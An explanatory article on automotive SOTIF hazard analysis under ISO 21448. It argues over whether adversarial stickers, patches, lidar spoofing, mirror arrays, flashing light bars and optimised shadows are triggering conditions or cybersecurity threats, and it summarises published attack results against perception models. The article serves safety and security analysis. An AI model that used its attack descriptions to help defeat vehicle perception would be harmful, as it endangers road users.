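# Adversarial attacks as deliberately induced triggering conditions in the hazard analysis of perception systems

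## How SOTIF analysis explains perception failures

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the part of automotive safety engineering that covers vehicles behaving dangerously even though nothing in them has broken. It matters most for functions that rely on perception, which is the work of the cameras, radar, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and software that detect what is around the vehicle. The method comes from ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) for emergency intervention systems and for driving automation from Level 1, where the system helps with steering or speed, to Level 5, where it drives everywhere without a driver.

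ISO 21448 is fairly new. A provisional version, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), dealt mainly with driver assistance. A second edition of the full standard is in preparation, and ISS, the Serbian standards institute, records that a working-draft study began on 3 July 2026. The standard already carries legal weight. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) note that the UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires auditors to be competent in ISO 21448, and that under German rules compliance with it is enough for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

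### Unsafe without a fault

Carmakers already had a safety standard, ISO 26262. It covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed chip or a software bug. Engineers ask what a malfunction could make the vehicle do, rate the danger in a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), and set safety goals that the design must meet. This approach assumes that a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent, an assumption that Koopman and Widen (2024) make explicit in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*.

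Engineers can write down what a brake controller should do for every position of the pedal, but nobody can write down what a perception system should report for every camera image. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) discusses this problem for the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a driving system is specified to work. An ODD description can list weather, road features and kinds of road user, but the possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite and cannot be specified in detail. A pedestrian detector can therefore meet its specification, run on hardware with no faults and still miss a pedestrian.

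ISO calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, which can be in the system's specification or its performance. If the specification omits an uncommon road sign, the system cannot handle that sign properly, however well it is built. A sensor with too short a range is a performance insufficiency. Machine learning makes such gaps harder to find. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, mention models that react unpredictably to new events or inconsistently to similar inputs.

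The conditions that expose these weaknesses are often mundane. In the 2019 version, ISO listed a rising sun in front of a video camera, rain and snow on a radar, and a heavy woollen coat, which can affect ultrasonic sensors. In October 2024 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a partial automation system, after four reported crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them the car killed a pedestrian. NHTSA had counted nine crashes by the time it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. The upgrade came on 18 March 2026 and covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Tesla North's *NHTSA Probes Tesla FSD Performance in Glare and Low Visibility* (2026). An engineering analysis is a stage of investigation, not a finding that the system is defective. NHTSA is examining whether the system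 detects and responds to poor visibility, which is a typical SOTIF question.

### From trigger to harm

SOTIF analysis explains a perception failure as a chain of causes that starts with a triggering condition. ISO defines this as a specific condition of a driving scenario that acts as "an initiator for a subsequent system reaction" contributing to hazardous behaviour. The full definition also covers conditions that stop a system from catching foreseeable misuse by its user. A scenario here is a stretch of driving described as a sequence of scenes, with the actions and events that connect them.

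In ISO's example, a car is driving on a highway with automated emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when it detects an imminent collision. The system misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead, and the car brakes at "X g for Y seconds"; the standard does not specify values for X and Y.

The triggering condition in this example is the circumstance that leads to the misidentification. It might be a large metal sign on the outside of a bend, which is briefly straight ahead of the car and returns a strong radar echo. The presence of a sign is not enough by itself, since the same car passes thousands of signs without braking. The triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency, which ISO describes as low accuracy of perception or misclassification by the algorithm. This insufficiency has been in the car since it was built, but it has no effect on most journeys.

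The perception element now reports a vehicle that does not exist. This is an output insufficiency, a wrong or missing output from one element, and the car has not yet done anything dangerous. If the braking function acts on the false report, the whole vehicle brakes for no reason, which is hazardous behaviour. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) work through the same example in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* and name two hazards that can follow, a collision from behind and occupants falling inside the vehicle.

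A hazard is a potential source of harm. It becomes a hazardous event when it coincides with a situation in which somebody can get hurt, for instance when another car is following closely. If the driver behind does not brake or swerve in time, the cars collide, and any injury to the people in them is the harm. Damage to the cars alone does not count as harm, because ISO 21448 uses the definition in ISO 26262, which covers only people.

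Putze and colleagues found that neither standard defines "hazardous behaviour", although the definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all depend on it. Defining it by its causes would be circular, so they propose defining it by its consequences, as behaviour of the functionality that can lead to a hazard. In practice, the term refers to what the whole vehicle does or fails to do, which is enough to distinguish it from an error inside the perception software.

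The difference between the two matters because many perception errors do not make the vehicle behave incorrectly. Abrecht and colleagues describe a car that encounters a sign requiring it to stop, of a type absent from its training data. If the perception model does not recognise the sign, the car may drive on. If the model mistakes it for another sign that also requires a stop, the output is wrong but the car still behaves correctly. Other parts of the vehicle can also compensate for an error. The 2019 version of ISO's SOTIF document describes an optical illusion of a child running into the road, which some areas use to alert drivers. The picture can make a camera system detect a child who is not there, but radar or an analysis of how the image moves as the car approaches can prevent the false braking.

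The danger of a perception error also depends on how long it lasts. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, observe that a detector may miss an obstacle in a single frame without harm, since the car can make up for the lost braking by braking harder afterwards. If the miss persists as the car approaches the obstacle, making up for it can become impossible. They therefore propose looking for hazardous patterns of errors, such as the total time an obstacle goes undetected during an approach, instead of single errors. The same distinction arises in research on attacks. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) examines whether a larger fall in a model's accuracy means greater danger on the road, and why detection precision and driving safety do not always change together.

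### Severity, exposure, controllability and occurrence

Engineers use four quantities to describe how bad and how likely the outcome of such a chain is. Severity, exposure and controllability come from ISO 26262, and ISO 21448 adds occurrence.

Severity is an estimate of how much harm people could suffer in a hazardous event. In the emergency braking example, it depends largely on the speed at which the following car hits, so a designer can lower it by capping how hard the system may brake. Controllability is the ability of the people involved, including those outside the car, to avoid the harm by reacting in time. With false braking, the reaction of the driver behind matters most.

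Exposure means being in a situation where the hazardous behaviour, if it happened, could cause harm. Occurrence is the probability of encountering the triggering condition while the function is operating. They are easy to confuse because both concern how often a car meets certain circumstances. In the braking example, occurrence depends on how often the car meets a road sign under circumstances that make the system mistake the sign for a vehicle, while exposure depends on how often someone is close behind. On an empty highway at night, the car may meet the misleading sign and brake sharply without endangering anyone behind. In dense traffic with no such sign, someone is always close behind, but the triggering condition is absent.

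Czarnecki and Kuwajima sort conditions by whether each one affects what the sensors receive and whether it affects how the system's behaviour leads to harm. An obstacle's colour affects the camera's input but not how a failure to brake leads to a crash. Road friction can decide whether the car stops in time, but a camera does not register it. The obstacle's presence affects both the sensor input and how the behaviour leads to harm. Triggering conditions always affect the system's input, while exposure depends on the conditions under which the behaviour can hurt someone.

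Engineers cannot assume that a triggering condition occurs independently of exposure to the scenario in which it matters. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic*, note that under ISO 21448 anyone who uses exposure to argue for lower risk must account for the statistical dependence between the scenario and the trigger. For example, low sun tends to coincide with commuter traffic in some seasons, so multiplying their separate frequencies would understate how often they occur together.

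Putze and colleagues describe an automated car following a truck that has plates of ice on top of its load. The car's sensors can observe the load only to a limited extent, and the car keeps its usual distance when it should fall back. Failing to fall back is the hazardous behaviour, and the ice on the truck is its triggering condition. If the ice falls, it also turns the short distance into a hazardous event. Exposure depends partly on the car, since a system that tends to take highway routes, or is permitted to operate only behind another vehicle, will be behind trucks more often.

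The four quantities enter the analysis at different points. In the first evaluation of a hazard, engineers treat severity and controllability as yes-or-no questions and leave exposure out. They drop a hazardous behaviour from the analysis if every hazard it can lead to is either controllable in general or harmless. False emergency braking stays in because it can cause a rear-end collision, which is neither controllable in general nor harmless. Putze and colleagues criticise this step as a regression from the finer grading in ISO 26262 and find no general reason in the standard for the change.

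For the behaviours that remain, the engineers set an acceptance criterion, the level of residual risk that counts as acceptable. They can base it on a comparison, as in the braking example, where unintended braking by the system must not be more likely than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. They then turn the criterion into a validation target that can be tested, such as a number of hours driven without hazardous behaviour. How often a trigger occurs matters at this stage because risk combines the severity of harm with its probability, and a trigger that cars rarely encounter adds little to that probability.

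### The four scenario areas

No team can list every circumstance that might mislead a perception system. ISO 21448 therefore sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the engineers know of them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. The 2022 edition replaced the 2019 version's terms "safe" and "unsafe" with "not hazardous" and "hazardous".

| Area | Scenarios | What the engineers try to do |
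|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Maintain or enlarge the area |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Evaluate the risk, then improve the function or restrict its use until the risk is acceptable |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Discover scenarios and show that the remaining risk is low enough |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | Nothing directly; the area is there for completeness |

The misleading road sign begins in Area 3 because nobody has thought of it and the cars will brake when they encounter it. If a test vehicle brakes for no apparent reason on a bend and an engineer traces the cause to the sign, the scenario moves to Area 2, where the team can estimate its risk and change the system, perhaps by requiring a second sensor to confirm the vehicle ahead. If the change works, the scenario moves to Area 1. Over a development project, Areas 2 and 3 should shrink and Area 1 should grow.

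The size of an area in the 2022 model represents the number of scenarios in it, not the amount of danger. Reichenbächer and colleagues stress this point, and add that the argument for safety also needs the severity of the harm and the probability of each scenario. A short list of known hazardous scenarios can carry more risk than a long one. The 2019 text was looser on this point and referred to showing that Areas 2 and 3 were sufficiently small and that the residual risk was therefore acceptable.

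Engineers can test the system's response to a known scenario directly, but a low average risk is not enough to make that response acceptable. ISO's 2019 version gave the example of a particular structure that always makes the emergency braking system brake excessively. The probability of meeting that structure may be tiny across a whole fleet, but the system's response to it can still be unacceptable. The 2022 edition similarly requires that no known scenario lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users. This is the only part of the basic method in which a trigger's rarity is not enough to make its risk acceptable, and it protects people only from scenarios already identified.

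Engineers have to show, through indirect evidence, that the likelihood of meeting an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour is sufficiently small. The recommended methods include searching real traffic for new scenarios, long-term testing with a fleet, and varying the parameters of scenarios systematically or at random. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) finds sixteen suggested methods for evaluating the residual risk, but no prescribed figures for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. Manufacturers also have to monitor vehicles in the field after the sale, because new triggers can come to light and the world can change. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which are missing from many of the datasets used to train detectors, so a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians.

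### Adversarial examples, patches and spoofed signals

Glare, ice and badly placed signs are natural triggering conditions, meaning that nobody brought them about to make a driving system fail. The picture of the running child also counts as natural, even though someone put it on the road deliberately, because it was meant to slow human drivers and not to fool a camera. An induced triggering condition is one that someone brings about to make the system fail. Security researchers have studied several ways of doing this.

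An adversarial example is an input optimised to make a learned model give a wrong output. An attacker can measure how small changes to the input affect the output, then use those measurements to search for a combination of changes that pushes the model towards a wrong answer. A person would often hardly notice these changes. In the basic form of the attack, the attacker alters the image data, which requires some access to the data between camera and model.

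An adversarial patch needs no such access, because it is an adversarial example printed or displayed as a pattern in the scene. The attacker optimises the pattern within one visible area, usually over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions, so that it remains effective as the camera moves.

Sensor spoofing means sending a sensor fake signals to produce a false reading. A lidar, for example, calculates distance from the time a laser pulse takes to return, so a pulse from another source that arrives at the right moment can register as an object where there is none.

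All of these fit into the causal chain fairly easily. Abrecht and colleagues use an adversarial patch to illustrate it. The patch is the triggering condition, the model's brittleness is the source of the functional insufficiency, the missed stop sign is the output insufficiency, and the car's failure to stop is the hazardous behaviour. However, researchers usually classify such work as cybersecurity, as *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) observes, and ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope.

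The patch differs from the other examples in how it comes to be on the road. The misleading sign on the bend stands where a road authority happened to put it, and a fleet that drives enough kilometres will give some idea of how often cars meet signs like it. With a patch, someone has chosen the place, the time and the pattern, possibly after studying the model it is meant to defeat. SOTIF analysis relies on estimates of how often triggers occur and on tests that sample traffic scenarios, which raises the question of how well it works when someone chooses the triggering condition.

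## Whether an attack counts as a triggering condition

A sticker that makes a car miss a stop sign fits the chain of causes in ISO's SOTIF standard, but the standard excludes cybersecurity threats. If a carmaker assigns safety analysis and security analysis to different teams, each team may consider the sticker the other's responsibility, so that neither analyses it.

### What ISO includes and excludes

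ISO (2022) defines a triggering condition by its effect on the system and doesn't mention how the condition arose or what anyone intended. In the same standard, a scene can include traffic signs and other road infrastructure, an action is an act by any actor in the scene, and an actor can be a person. These definitions can therefore cover both a person putting a sticker on a sign and the altered sign that cars later encounter.

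Abrecht and colleagues, engineers at the German car parts supplier Bosch, call the adversarial patch in their stop sign example the triggering condition, just as the unfamiliar sign is in their example without an attacker. They use the patch to illustrate why neural networks fail, and do not argue that ISO 21448 obliges carmakers to analyse patches. The example therefore shows that the concept fits attacks, but does not establish whether the standard applies to them.

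Three of the standard's exclusions might matter here. The scope clause excludes cybersecurity threats and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which ISO calls feature abuse. ISO also defines misuse as usage that the manufacturer or service provider did not intend, but excludes deliberate alterations of the system and use intended to cause harm.

The limits on feature abuse and misuse have little bearing on the sticker, because both concern people who use the system. A driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel so that the car detects hands on it is abusing a feature. Someone who puts a sticker on a public sign is not using the car and may never see it. Only the exclusion of cybersecurity threats could plausibly cover this person, and ISO 21448 does not define a cybersecurity threat.

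The introduction to the standard gives some guidance in a table that matches the causes of hazardous events with the standards that cover them. Four of the causes are external factors:

| External cause | Standards that ISO assigns to it |
|---|---|
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse by the user or by other road participants | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 |
| Attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities | ISO/SAE 21434 |
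| Impact from active infrastructure, communication between vehicles, and external systems | ISO 21448, ISO 20077, ISO 26262, IEC 61508 |
| Impact from the vehicle's surroundings, such as other users, passive infrastructure, weather or electromagnetic interference | ISO 21448, ISO 26262, and standards on electrical disturbances |

Users of ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity engineering standard for road vehicles, carry out a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) to work out what an attacker could do to a vehicle, how easily, and with what damage. A sticker on a sign could be classed as an attack or as part of the surroundings.

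### The sticker as surroundings or as attack

The argument for putting the sticker under surroundings is that it changes only the appearance of a stop sign, which is passive infrastructure, and leaves the car's software, networks and sensors as the manufacturer delivered them. "Vehicle security vulnerabilities" would normally suggest something like an unprotected wireless interface, whereas the weakness here is a model that responds badly to certain patterns. ISO's examples of what can make a fault-free system dangerous include nearly the same weakness, a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input or to diverse environmental conditions. ISO adds that such factors are particularly relevant to machine learning.

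The opposite view is that the sticker is an attack whatever surface it is on. Whoever designed it chose the pattern because the model is weak against it, and security engineers call an exploitable weakness a vulnerability. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which sets binding rules on vehicle cybersecurity, defines a vulnerability as a weakness of an asset or protective measure that one or more threats can exploit. This definition does not require a coding error or physical contact between the attacker and the asset.

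European security bodies have treated sticker attacks as a security matter for some years. Dede, Naydenov and colleagues wrote the 2021 report *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They give paint on the road and stickers on a stop sign as typical attacks on a vehicle's AI, and point out that such attacks do not necessarily require access to the vehicle's internal systems. The French research project PRISSMA also classifies adversarial examples as cyber threats.

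The disagreement is about whether a model's brittleness is a performance insufficiency or a security vulnerability, and it is plainly both. Under ISO 21448, however, the exclusion of attacks probably takes precedence, because the scope clause determines where the standard applies and a broad definition inside the standard cannot extend it. The table supports this reading. ISO was willing to share responsibility among standards, since it assigns each of the other external causes to several, but it assigned attacks to ISO/SAE 21434 alone.

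However, ISO excludes only the threat. If dirt, peeling paint or an odd reflection can activate the same weakness as the sticker, the carmaker still has to address it under SOTIF. The exclusion matters most for a weakness that only an optimised pattern is known to activate.

### Cases that differ in cause or intent

Suppose a graffiti writer sprays a tag across part of a stop sign, and a car fails to recognise the sign. The writer acted deliberately, and probably illegally, but had no driving system in mind. This is a natural triggering condition, and it belongs in the SOTIF analysis as an effect of passive infrastructure. A TARA would leave it out because nobody set out to attack a vehicle. The SOTIF analysis is unlikely to omit it, since defaced signs are an ordinary part of traffic.

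An advertisement that shows a stop sign can cause the opposite error, making a car stop where the road does not require it. The advertiser wanted the attention of human drivers, so SOTIF covers the poster, as it does the painted child from ISO's 2019 version. Responsibility can shift if someone breaks into the controls of an electronic billboard and displays the same picture to make cars brake. This is a cyberattack, but the computer under attack belongs to the billboard company. ISO keeps the effects of external systems within SOTIF, and UNECE requires carmakers to consider interactions with external systems in their security assessment. The SOTIF and security teams therefore both have grounds to take the case, but each could leave it to the other or to the billboard's owner.

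A prank is harder to classify. Suppose a teenager holds up a stop sign at the kerb to see whether a driverless taxi will halt. The teenager induces the condition deliberately, to make the taxi stop when it should not, but means no harm. In its table, ISO extends foreseeable misuse to "other road participants", and its definition of misuse excludes only alterations of the system and use intended to cause harm. The prank could therefore count as misuse, which ISO treats as a potential triggering condition if it can directly initiate hazardous behaviour. However, misuse has to be a kind of usage, and the teenager is not using the taxi in any ordinary sense.

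The prank also exposes a different weakness from the one behind a missed sign, because the camera correctly detects a stop sign at the kerb. The specification may lack a rule for signs held by people with no authority to stop traffic, and that rule must still let the car obey a school crossing guard. SOTIF engineers are the right people to write it. The prank could easily go unanalysed, because a safety team may set it aside as deliberate and a security team may set it aside because it involves no hacking.

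An optimised sticker leaves less doubt about intent, because its designer computed the pattern to defeat a perception model and placed it in view of passing cars. The TARA should cover this case. The security team can still miss it if their list of things to protect consists of control units, networks and cryptographic keys, since the attack goes through none of them in the usual way. The safety team, relying on ISO's exclusion, would not analyse it either. The possible harm makes this a more serious gap than the prank.

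An optimised pattern is not always an attack on a car. A pedestrian might wear a jacket printed to hide people from surveillance cameras, and a car's detector might miss the pedestrian too. The print is an adversarial example, but nobody intended to make a driving system fail, so for the car it is a natural triggering condition and belongs to SOTIF. If somebody wore the same jacket to provoke a driverless car, the case would belong to the TARA. A safety team that excludes everything adversarial from its SOTIF analysis would wrongly exclude the first case.

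The attack that most clearly belongs under security is aiming a laser at a lidar to create a false object. The attacker sends a signal into one of the vehicle's electronic components, which is close to the conventional idea of a cyberattack. Pulses from another car's lidar might in principle accidentally produce a false reading too, and these would come under SOTIF as an effect of other road users. The attack belongs in the TARA and the interference in the SOTIF analysis. If both teams do their work, neither condition is likely to be missed, though the teams may study the same weakness in how the sensor rejects foreign pulses.

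These distinctions depend on facts about people that a vehicle's sensors do not record. After a crash at a stickered sign, an investigator may never learn whether the sticker was art, a joke or an attack. Carmakers have to monitor SOTIF incidents in the field, and under UNECE's rules they also have to detect cyberattacks and keep data for analysing them. A record of network traffic would not show a sticker, so investigators would need the camera images. They would also need to send an unexplained failure to both the SOTIF and cybersecurity teams before classifying it.

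### What other standards and laws require

ISO/SAE 21434 can cover attacks made through a vehicle's surroundings, but only if the analyst chooses to include them. According to the wording reproduced on Vicky's personal website, the standard defines an attack path as a set of deliberate actions and attack feasibility as how easily those actions can be carried out. Sticking a pattern on a sign is a deliberate action, and often an easy one. The standard defines an asset as anything that has value or contributes to it, and compromising one of an asset's security properties can lead to damage. If the analyst lists the perception system's correct output as an asset, the TARA will cover the sticker as a way of compromising that output. An analyst who lists only hardware and data connections may miss it.

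Under UN Regulation No. 155, which has legal force, an approval authority must refuse a vehicle type if the manufacturer has not carried out an exhaustive risk assessment. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A camera and the computer behind it are electronic components, but it is unclear whether a printed pattern is a "cyber" threat to them. Other provisions favour a broad reading. UNECE defines a threat as any potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or an individual. It also requires manufacturers to consider "other relevant threats" besides those listed in an annex.

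That annex includes the manipulation of information that a sensor collects, with the example of a magnet used against a sensor on the gearbox. As with the sticker, the sensor works properly but receives a false physical input, although the attacker has to reach the car to use the magnet. The duty to consider external systems gives less support for including the sticker, because the regulation defines a system as a set of components that implements a function, which hardly describes a painted sign. A careful manufacturer would include the sticker, but one that left it out could defend the omission. Authorities might not catch it, because they test a sample of risks and concentrate on those that the manufacturer's own assessment rated high.

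New UN rules on automated driving leave this arrangement largely in place. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They consist of a Global Technical Regulation, which countries incorporate into their own law, and UN Regulation No. 185, under which authorities approve vehicle types. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and the draft counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object.

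The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring on the road than on fixed tests. A co-chair of the drafting group described them this way in March, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In January, the US regulator, NHTSA, asked for comments on the draft technical regulation. Its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) grouped the provisions under six headings, none of which was security. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the security company AUTOCRYPT, describes cybersecurity under the new rules as a responsibility over the vehicle's whole life, consistent with Regulation No. 155. That would put the sticker back under the older regulation, whose boundary is unclear.

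The safety benchmark might nevertheless require the safety case to cover the sticker. As AUTOCRYPT describes it, an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver, by preventing deaths and injuries that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. That description makes no exception for dangers created on purpose. A competent driver stops at a stop sign with a few stickers on it, and researchers have publicised such stickers for years. A manufacturer would therefore have difficulty arguing that the danger was unforeseeable or that avoiding it was too much to expect.

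Regulators are still working on the details. Proposed guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would change which cybersecurity incidents manufacturers must report. An earlier wording covered only incidents that compromised a safety-relevant control unit, while the proposal covers any identified cybersecurity threat to such a unit. A sticker compromises no control unit, so it is more likely to be reportable under the new wording, although the focus remains on the vehicle's computers. GlobalAutoRegs also records that a UN task force put a review of the new regulation's cyber requirements on its agenda for September 2026, and that in October the Netherlands proposed a separate management system for AI to complement those for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. An AI management system could make it clearer who is responsible for perception models,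 or it could add another team that expects someone else to handle attacks such as the sticker.

Standards for AI and automated driving approach the problem from the safety side. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) addresses the risk of undesired vehicle behaviour due to output insufficiencies, among other causes. A missed stop sign is an output insufficiency whether snow or a sticker caused it, so the document's scope includes the effects of an attack even if another team analyses the attacker. ISO has listed it for revision since 10 February 2026. ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 specification for designing and validating automated driving systems, addresses cybersecurity where it overlaps with safety. UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, calls for a security plan but leaves most security engineering to other standards.

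Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities, and it lists inputs designed to make a model err as one kind of attack. This supports the view that brittleness is a vulnerability. A separate paragraph requires resilience to errors and inconsistencies in the system's operating environment. The Act thus separates attacks from ordinary disturbances, much as ISO does, but makes the same provider responsible for both. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, however. The Act leaves type-approved vehicles to their own legislation and requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts new rules under that legislation.

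### Separate analyses or a shared one

The best reason for keeping attacks out of SOTIF is that SOTIF and security analyses need different evidence. SOTIF engineers use traffic data and test drives to estimate how often cars meet a condition, but they can't use these to estimate the frequency of an adversarial sticker that does not exist yet. Security analysts instead assess how hard it would be to make and place one, and that difficulty can change as soon as someone publishes a better method. For this reason, UNECE requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments current and to check whether their protective measures still work against new threats.

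The two analyses also need different skills. Dede and colleagues consider the lack of security expertise among developers and system designers a major barrier to building security into vehicles. A safety team asked to analyse attacks would often lack that expertise. The remedies may also differ. Abrecht and colleagues observe that very different triggering conditions can produce the same output insufficiency and require different countermeasures. Adding foreign stop signs to the training data should help a system recognise them, but there is little reason to expect it to stop an attacker who optimises a pattern against the retrained model.

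The argument for counting attacks as triggering conditions is that they can lead to the same hazards as accidental causes. If a car runs a stop sign, a driver on the crossing road has the same time to brake whether the cause was graffiti or an adversarial patch. The SOTIF team has already analysed this hazard, including its severity and controllability. A security team that repeats the analysis may rate the same crash differently.

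The perception engineers also have to do much of the repair. Encryption and access control can protect the data between a camera and a computer, but they cannot help when the camera accurately records a misleading sign. The countermeasures to adversarial examples that Abrecht and colleagues name include adversarial training, which adds such examples to the training data, and sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors. Fusion can also help when a model's predictions are unstable over time, so one design change may address both attacks and natural failures. Dede and colleagues want systematic validation to cover both unexpected situations and malicious actions, and they recommend teams that combine automotive, machine learning and security experts.

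These arguments are compatible because they concern different parts of the causal chain. The reasons for separation apply to the attacker, whose skill and opportunities a security analyst can judge better, while the reasons for inclusion apply to the functional insufficiency and its consequences, which the safety team has to understand anyway. A carmaker can therefore assign the attacker to security analysts and the rest to the safety team without contradicting ISO, whether or not it also combines its HARA and TARA.

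For the division to work, the security team has to treat the vehicle's surroundings as a possible route of attack. The safety team has to include in its SOTIF analysis any weakness that attackers or security researchers have demonstrated, even when it knows of no natural condition that would activate it. If it leaves the weakness out, the analysis won't cover it until a natural condition exposes it on the road.

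## How attacker-made conditions differ from natural ones

Some weaknesses that attackers can use also have natural triggers. A driver-assistance camera that fails to detect a car with flashing lights can fail near a real police car, or near a light bar that someone has set up to cause a crash. Other weaknesses have no known natural trigger. A detector that fails on one optimised sticker may never encounter a similar pattern unless someone prints it.

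Induced triggering conditions therefore fall into two groups. A copied condition reproduces something that also happens naturally, such as a shadow, a dazzling light or a picture of a person. An optimised pattern comes from a search for whatever makes the model fail, and it almost never occurs by chance. A coarser division is more common. For example, JRC's *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), a brief from the European Commission's research centre, separates malfunctions in natural driving conditions from those an adversary causes, but does not subdivide the second group.

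The finer division matters for SOTIF because engineers estimate the failures a condition will cause by multiplying how often cars meet it by how likely the system is to fail when they do. When an attacker copies a natural condition, its natural frequency no longer applies, but tests still provide some evidence about the likelihood of failure. An optimised pattern almost never appears in records of natural driving, so the estimate is close to zero even if the system fails every time it meets the pattern.

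### Copied conditions

The clearest example is emergency lighting. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 to film a car with a blue and red light bar, off for 15 seconds and then on for 15 seconds. They ran four common object detectors on the frames. The confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off but fluctuated once they were on, at times dropping below 0.4 in three of the detectors. A detector reports an object only when its confidence score exceeds a threshold, so the car could be missing from the output in some frames. The effect also appeared in footage from other commercial driver-assistance cameras, mainly in the dark.

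The research came after 16 incidents in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detector, so their results do not establish why those cars crashed. However, NHTSA told the researchers it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights.

The same model of light bar creates a natural triggering condition when a police officer switches it on and an induced one when an attacker does. Feldman and colleagues analyse both cases and compare the weakness to Rowhammer, a reliability problem in computer memory that attackers later used to break into computers. When they reported their findings, Tesla replied that adversarial changes to the environment were outside its bug bounty programme for security flaws. If the report had mentioned only police cars, the same weakness would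 be an ordinary SOTIF problem.

Suppose a fleet meets a parked emergency vehicle with flashing lights once every 50,000 kilometres of night driving. Even if that average is accurate across all roads, it doesn't apply to a road where an attacker leaves a light bar flashing every evening, because every passing car meets it. The average depends on how often emergency vehicles stop on roads, which is unrelated to the attacker's decisions. The attacker can also choose a dark bend where drivers have little time to react.

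Abrecht and colleagues point out that standard training gives every example equal weight, so a condition influences the model in proportion to how often it appears in the data. A model can therefore handle a rare condition badly with little effect on its average performance. An attacker who copies that condition makes it common at one place, but the model has still learned little from it.

Engineers can rely more on what they know about the system's response. If a detector loses the vehicle in a fifth of approaches to real police cars, it should do so in roughly a fifth of approaches to a copy under the same conditions. An attacker who can choose the flash pattern and the darkness should be able to cause failures more often, so the natural failure rate is best treated as a low estimate of the rate under attack.

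Attackers can also copy natural conditions that affect other sensors. Glass walls and polished metal can confuse a lidar by reflecting its pulses. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used an array of six mirrors to produce such reflections deliberately, and a test car running the open-source driving software Autoware detected a vehicle that was not there. With the mirrors at one angle, the false vehicle appeared very close as the car was completing a turn, and the car stopped at once. At another angle, the false vehicle appeared earlier, and the car slowed briefly before stopping.

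### Optimised patterns

An optimised pattern would occur naturally too rarely for any amount of driving to measure, and its frequency is hard to estimate. A grid of only 10 by 10 black and white squares has about 10³⁰ possible arrangements, and a printed patch has far more. But the attacker designs the patch to remain effective as the camera moves, so many variations of it would also work, and the natural frequency is higher than one in 10³⁰.

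Engineers already list emergency lights as a triggering condition, and they have recordings of the lights and some measured failures. If they learn of an attacker, they can correct the rate. An optimised pattern is not on their list, they have no recordings of it, and they can find out how the system responds only by carrying out the attacker's search themselves.

For estimating how often a condition occurs, it is more useful to ask whether it happens naturally than whether the system is doing what its designers intended. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) suggests the second distinction. In one experiment, a projector casts false lane markings onto a track, and the paper describes such attacks as ones that "exploit the model's intended functionality rather than its vulnerabilities". This description fits the projector well, because a car is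 supposed to follow lane markings and a person might follow them too, but it does not fit the emergency lights. Flashing lights are an everyday condition, yet no designer intended them to make a detector lose a car.

### Shadows, leaves and other borderline cases

Shadows fall on road signs naturally, but Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, searched for triangular ones that would make a classifier misread a sign. In digital tests, they found such a shadow for 98% of the images in a set of US signs and 90% in a German set. Outdoors, they used cardboard to cast a shadow on a 25 mph speed limit sign, and the classifier misread the sign in every frame of a video filmed while approaching it, nearly always as 35 mph.

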